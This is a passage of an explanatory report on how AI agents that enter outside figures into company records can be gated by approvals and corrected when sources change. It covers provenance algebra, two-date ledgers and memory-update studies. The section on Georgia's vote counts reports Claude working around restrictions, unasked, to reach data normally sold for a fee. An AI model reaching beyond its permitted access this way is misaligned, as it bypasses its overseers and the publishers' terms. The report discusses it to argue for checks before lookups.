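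Zhao and colleagues also let an agent act only if, for each claim behind the action, the agent has seen that it is true, the user has confirmed it, or the agent discloses it while the user can still undo the action. The last option suits ledgers, because an agent could book a doubtful rate as provisional and tell the accountant before the month closes. Software should send that notice, because agents can't be relied on to do it. When the researchers made actions reversible for 13 earlier agents, 12 still acted despite a count of two, and 11 of those told the user about the doubt in at most half of the cases.

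This option isn't available for irreversible entries. DAPLab contrasts an agent that estimates revenue from financial records, where a mistake produces a wrong answer, with one that files the company's taxes, where a mistake ends up in a legally binding document. The same rate can therefore need no approval in a budget forecast but require a signature in a tax return.

### When the lookup itself needs consent

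Most lookups are harmless, and requiring approval for each one would tire reviewers without any benefit. A few can cause harm even if the company never uses the answer.

The simplest case is a lookup that costs money. A company can approve such lookups in advance up to a limit, such as $5 per query and $200 a month from a named supplier, and have the payment system enforce that limit.

Terms of use are harder to handle. A website may show its rates free of charge but forbid automated collection, or forbid customers from storing the numbers in another database. An employee who clicks "accept" may not have the authority to bind the company. If the terms forbid the use, nobody inside the company can approve it, because permission has to come from the publisher.

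Looking up a person's address or credit history can break privacy law even if the agent never records the result. A manager's approval doesn't make an illegal lookup legal. The company's privacy staff should decide which types of lookup are allowed, and for what purposes, before any agent runs one.

Finally, a query may reveal a secret even when the answer is public. Suppose a company plans to buy a competitor, and its agent searches the web for the tax due on a purchase of that competitor's shares. The tax rate is public, but the search provider now has a record of the plan. An agent can avoid this by downloading the whole tax table and searching it on the company's own computers.

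Internal databases raise some of the same problems. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) recommends that software outside the model check permissions before any query runs, covering the customer or company, the area of the business and the individual fields. If a name matches several customers, the agent should pause and let the user choose. The permission check has to come before the user sees the matches, because the list could reveal customers the user isn't allowed to know about.

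In a small test with 21 questions about invented data, an agent without these steps broke the access rules seven times and gave eight confidently wrong answers, while an agent with them did neither. Both were 90% accurate on the questions they both chose to answer, so the improvement came from declining to answer the right questions. Both agents received the same ready-made interpretation of each question, so the test doesn't cover cases where a model misunderstands the request and software checks the wrong permission.

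### Georgia's vote counts

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data, including data behind a fee. Some of the incidents involved US government agency websites. Anthropic didn't name the agencies but said it had notified each one and briefed the White House, and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

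Two weeks later, Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, connected the company to vote counts from Georgia. An Anthropic spokesperson told them that the company had been using the model for an internal statistics project with public data. The model sought access to "information normally available for a fee" without being asked to. Anthropic said it had since introduced measures to block such actions. The model took only aggregate counts. Wickert and Groves (2026), in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, report that both Anthropic and the state confirmed that it obtained no individual voter records, changed nothing, and didn't enter the voter registration system.

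Georgia disputes that there was a payment barrier. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026), its secretary of state's office said the counts were on the state's free public data hub and that Anthropic had confirmed the agent bypassed no paywall. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Wickert and Groves that anyone could derive the counts from data the state provides for a fee. Both accounts could be partly right if the counts were free in one place and part of a paid product in another. The office says Anthropic first contacted it on 8 October, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia Secretary of State says AI bot had no access* (2026), so more than two weeks passed before the public learned which state was involved.

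The counts came from the official source and may well have been correct, so if an agent had entered them in a register, a reviewer of the source or the entry would probably have approved them. Only a check before the lookup could have caught the problem. Anthropic's staff had approved a project that used public data, but that didn't settle what the model should do when it reached data that cost money. Software can stop an agent whenever it meets a fee, login or licence that nobody has cleared, and show it to a person. In Georgia's case, someone who knew about the free data hub could have sent the agent there.

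### Defaults in current products

Claude Code originally required approval by default for every file write and every command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), but it could generally read files without asking (Mboizi, *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, 2026). In effect, users had to approve entries but hardly any lookups. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approvals, and it made this mode the default for individual and Team subscribers from 14 August. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user. Hyrax reports that large-company customers, and those who use Claude through its API or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, still have to turn auto mode on.

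OpenAI has set different approval rules. When it launched in July 2025, ChatGPT agent required permission for consequential actions such as purchases. By late 2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could edit files in its working folder without approval but by default needed approval to use the network. For outside figures, the Codex default is closer to requiring approval for the lookup than for the entry.

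Many agents reach outside data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. Under the June 2025 version of its specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol can't enforce this, so each application sets its own default. A tool's developer can label it as read-only or destructive, and applications should assume that an unlabelled tool may change or destroy data. The labels are only hints, and under the specification, applications should not trust them unless they trust the server that provides the tool.

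None of the labels covers price, terms of use or personal data. A paid credit database could truthfully carry the read-only label. If an application approves read-only tools automatically, an agent could then run up charges and search for people by name without asking anyone.

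## Correcting records when a source changes or proves wrong

Approval can't stop every wrong entry, and a correct one can go out of date. After an agent has used a figure in hundreds of entries, the publisher may revise it, withdraw it or admit that it was false.

The remedy depends on whether the value was right when the agent wrote it. If a legislature raises a sales tax from 19% to 20% on 1 January, December's entries at 19% remain right, and the company only has to use the new rate from January. Backdating the new rate would falsify December's sales. If the agent copied a wrong exchange rate from one of the European Central Bank's faulty PDFs, the entry was never right, so the company has to correct it as of its original date, along with everything it calculated from that rate. Correcting the rate only from today would leave the earlier figures wrong.

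International accounting standards make a similar distinction. A company applies a changed estimate from the period of the change onwards, but if it finds a material error in an earlier year, it restates that year's figures.

Revised statistics are harder to classify. A first estimate of economic growth is the official figure on the day an agent records it, but the statistical office may replace it two months later. A contract that refers to the first published figure still needs the old number, while a forecast needs the new one.

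A source's withdrawal doesn't show whether the value taken from it was right. *REMM* (2026), which describes a memory for robots, gives the example of a robot inferring an object's location from a record that the object is in a bowl. If the robot learns that the object isn't in the bowl, it no longer has a reason to believe the inferred location, but it still doesn't know where the object is. Similarly, if a website withdraws its exchange rates, the company loses its evidence for 1.10, but 1.10 may still be the correct rate, so the agent should look up the rate elsewhere.

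### Records with two dates

A ledger that stores one date per entry can't show whether a new figure reflects a change in the world or corrects a mistake. Database designers solve this by recording two periods for each row. Valid time is the period when the fact was true, and transaction time is the period when the row was the database's current version.

Suppose the agent books the Lyon invoice, dated 3 November, at 1.08. An accountant notices on 12 November and corrects the rate to 1.10. The invoice is still unpaid on 30 November, so the company converts the debt again at that day's closing rate of 1.12. The table of what the company owes then has four rows:

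| Amount owed | Applies from | Applies until | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $270,000 | 3 November | open | 5 November | 12 November |
| $275,000 | 3 November | open | 12 November | 30 November |
| $275,000 | 3 November | 30 November | 30 November | current |
| $280,000 | 30 November | open | 30 November | current |

The accountant's correction changes the amount but keeps the starting date, because $270,000 was never right. The month-end conversion keeps $275,000 for most of November and adds a new amount from the 30th, because $275,000 was right until then. The software keeps every row, and when a new row replaces an old one, it only fills in the replacement date on the old row.

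The company can now see both what it owed on 10 November ($275,000, in the third row) and what its ledger showed that day ($270,000, in the first row). An auditor would need the ledger figure to explain why a cash forecast from 10 November was $5,000 too low.

### Finding every affected entry

If each entry links to its source, in PROV or another format, software can follow the links in reverse to list everything that depends on a bad source. The links have to be specific. Only some of the ECB's PDF files were wrong, so if the links named only the bank, the software would flag thousands of correct entries.

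A list of sources for each entry is also too crude, because some entries would survive the loss of one source and others wouldn't. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, gave databases an algebra that separates the two. Each input gets its own label, and the database combines the labels as it calculates:

- **+** joins alternatives, any one of which is enough to produce the result.
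- **×** joins inputs that the result needs together.
- **0** stands for an input that is absent.

The usual rules of arithmetic apply, so 0 + a = a and 0 × a = 0. To remove a bad input, the software sets its label to zero and simplifies.

Suppose the agent has booked two invoices. For the one from Lyon, it found the rate of 1.10 both on a currency website and in a central bank's table. For a €40,000 invoice from Lille, dated a day later, it found a rate of 1.09 on the website alone. Call the invoices i and j, the website w and the bank's table b. The website then withdraws its November rates, so w becomes 0:

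| Dollar total | Label | Label when w = 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, $275,000 | i × (w + b) | i × b | Stands |
| Lille, $43,600 | j × w | 0 | Needs a new rate |

The Lyon total remains valid because the bank's table gives the same rate independently of the website. The weakest-support rule for authority uses the same formula, but replaces × with the minimum and + with the maximum.

An example from Green and colleagues shows why a plain list of inputs isn't enough to tell which results still hold when an input proves false. Two results of a database query have the same list of inputs, {r, s}, but their labels are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The query can produce the first result in two ways from r alone, the second in two ways from s alone, and either of them in one way from r and s together. If r turns out to be false, the first label becomes 0, so that result no longer has any support,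 while the second becomes 2s² and still holds.

The 2007 algebra determines whether a result survives, but not what happens to a sum. The company's purchases from both suppliers come to $318,600, and that number changes if either part does. Keeping a separate row for every combination of surviving entries quickly becomes impractical, since 20 invoices have over a million combinations. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, attach labels to the amounts inside the sum instead:

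total = x × 275,000 + y × 43,600

Here x and y are 1 for an entry that stands and 0 for one that doesn't. Setting y to 0 leaves $275,000. The company still owes the Lille supplier, so it shouldn't publish that figure as its total, but the formula shows which part it has to recalculate.

### Labels for text that a model wrote

Ordinary code can write these labels when it multiplies an amount by a rate. But when a model writes a summary or decides that two names refer to the same company, only the model can supply the label, and the label may be wrong.

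Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested clean-up after retractions on a database of linked facts that a Claude model had built from 300 abstracts of cancer papers. Journals had retracted 61 of the papers. Before any clean-up, 32.2% of searches returned at least one item that the model no longer produced when the retracted evidence was removed. Deleting the facts that came directly from the retracted papers, the usual method, lowered the share only to 28.0%, because summaries and inferred links remained.

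Rebuilding the database without the retracted papers didn't isolate their effect, because builds differed even when their sources were the same. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248.

Choudhary therefore had the model label each item with the alternative sets of evidence that support it. To check the labels, Choudhary removed the bad evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. After the retractions, labels on merged names matched the test results 68% of the time, and labels on summaries only a third of the time. Most of the wrong labels meant keeping items that should have been removed. The retractions affected only seven summaries, but a second kind of deletion affected 25 and gave a similar result.

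The summaries did badly because one label covered several sentences, so evidence for one sentence could keep the whole summary in place. When the model labelled each sentence separately, the labels agreed with the test for all 61 sentences that the test could decide after the retractions. This is another reason to link each claim in a case file to its own evidence, so that a correction can remove one sentence and keep the rest.

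### The MATRIX study

According to *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026), a company that can't tell which work depends on a changed source must either keep using outdated results or repeat everything. Salas (2026) tested a more selective method in *Correct Is Not Governed* with MATRIX, a program that records which version of each policy and fact an agent's work depends on. When a new version arrives, MATRIX marks the dependent decisions, tasks and proofs of completion as stale, then issues replacement tasks. It keeps the old records in its log.

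In the test, an agent had completed six tasks for taking on a new supplier. A new privacy policy then changed the evidence required for one of them, the data-processing agreement. Salas compared MATRIX with a control that repeated all six tasks, and ran both three times:

| | MATRIX | Repeat everything |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended up to date | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tasks repeated over all runs | 3 | 18 |
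| Earlier proofs kept in each run | 5 | 0 |

Both methods gave a current result, so the benefit of MATRIX was less repeated work. The sixfold difference comes almost directly from the set-up, in which one task in six depended on the changed policy. The test shows that the software followed its links correctly, but it is weak evidence of how much work a real company would save. Salas wrote the case, declared the dependencies and told both systems about the change. The study didn't measure time or cost.

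A missing link would have left outdated work in place. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) lists dependencies that are easy to miss, such as shared prompts, model updates and a source name that starts pointing to different data. Unnecessary links cause sound decisions to be reopened. In another of Salas's tests, an agent with ordinary document search chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that didn't govern the decision, so a later change to one of those records would have reopened it.

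A rule that works on its author's own cases may also fail on others. Salas tested a MATRIX rule for detecting incomplete files on 30 synthetic files that separate AI agents had assembled. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete files, but also all seven complete ones.

For exchange rates, redoing every calculation is often better than repairing only the records known to be affected. Code can recalculate a thousand invoices in seconds and list the ones whose amounts changed, including those with missing links to their source. Selective repair is more useful when each task takes a person's time, or when a model would write something different on every attempt.

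### Noticing a change and repairing the value

An agent can notice that a value is out of date and still replace it with another wrong one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measured the two steps separately, using invented personal records. Some of the stored values depended on a definition, such as "important contacts" for people with at least a certain number of recent meetings. The share of changed values that end up right is:

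share right = (1 − m) × r + m × a

Here m is the share of changes the system misses, r is the share of its repairs that are correct, and a is the share of missed values that are correct anyway. After a definition changed, 7.5% of the affected values were correct in a memory system that detected no changes, compared with 6.7% in one that detected nearly every change and used a small model to recompute the values.

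None of the four open-weight models correctly repaired more than 25% of the changed values that depended on a definition, while code that applied the definition exactly repaired at least 91%. If a company's software misses 10% of changes and 5% of the missed values are right anyway, a 25% repair rate leaves 23% of all the changed values right, and a 91% rate leaves 82% right. A Claude model that saw every relevant record did almost as well as the exact code. Still, a company that changes its definition of "employee" should recount its staff with code, and use a model at most to write that code.

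### Correction or erasure

The four-row table keeps the false $270,000 indefinitely. One reason to delete it is that an agent that sees both amounts may use the wrong one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four statements at a time, including the latest version of a fact, and told them that newer statements replace older ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When the outdated version replaced one of those three, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Both models are small, and the test was unusually hard because the "latest" facts were invented and often contradicted what the models had learned in training.

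Deleting or overwriting the old value destroys the explanation for earlier decisions. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several memory designs on 100 cases in which a fact changed. Designs that kept old memories answered 95% to 100% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 42% for the design in which a model overwrote them. Each case had only six memories, so finding the old value was easy.

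Keeping the old value but leaving it out of ordinary searches solves both problems. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every version unchanged, marks the current one with a movable tag, and returns old versions only on request. For the Lyon invoice, the agent's usual query would return only current rows, and an auditor could request the older ones.

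Personal data may have to be deleted outright, because EU law gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, though not where another law obliges the company to keep the record. Deleting the original row isn't enough if a summary repeats it. Choudhary also warns that the re-derivation test can't establish whether erasure is complete, because a model may fill in the missing fact from its training and reach the same conclusion even if no source remains.

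### What lineage cannot reach

Once a report leaves the company, the company can't correct the copies itself. It can log each export as another item that depends on the rate, so it can still find which reports to reissue and whom to tell. To correct a filed tax return, it must file an amended one. By then, others may have reused the figure, as trade publications did with KPMG's false case studies.

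Correcting a ledger doesn't update agents' memories. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) infers that copies, summaries and derived rules each need their own check after someone removes the source. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined how memory tools respond when a later conversation only implies that a remembered fact has changed. LightMem, the best of the five existing tools tested, often retrieved the old entry that the new information contradicted, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

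Questions that assumed the old fact were especially hard. In the simpler cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that a fact had changed 92% of the time when asked about it directly, but it objected only 30% of the time when the question assumed the old fact was still true. A company can make its corrections explicit, which should help, but an employee who asks an agent to "use the 1.08 rate again" is also assuming that the old rate still applies. This is another reason for the agent to fetch the current rate.

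Correcting a record also doesn't undo a decision already carried out. Suppose purchases of $275,000 or more need a director's signature. At 1.08, the Lyon invoice came to $270,000 and went through without one. Software can rerun the rule on every corrected amount and pick out the few invoices where the outcome changes, but the director still has to decide whether to approve them after the fact. If an agent refused someone a benefit because it used an outdated income threshold, the applicant needs a new decision and perhaps back payment. The employee who maintains the threshold table usually has no authority to grant either.
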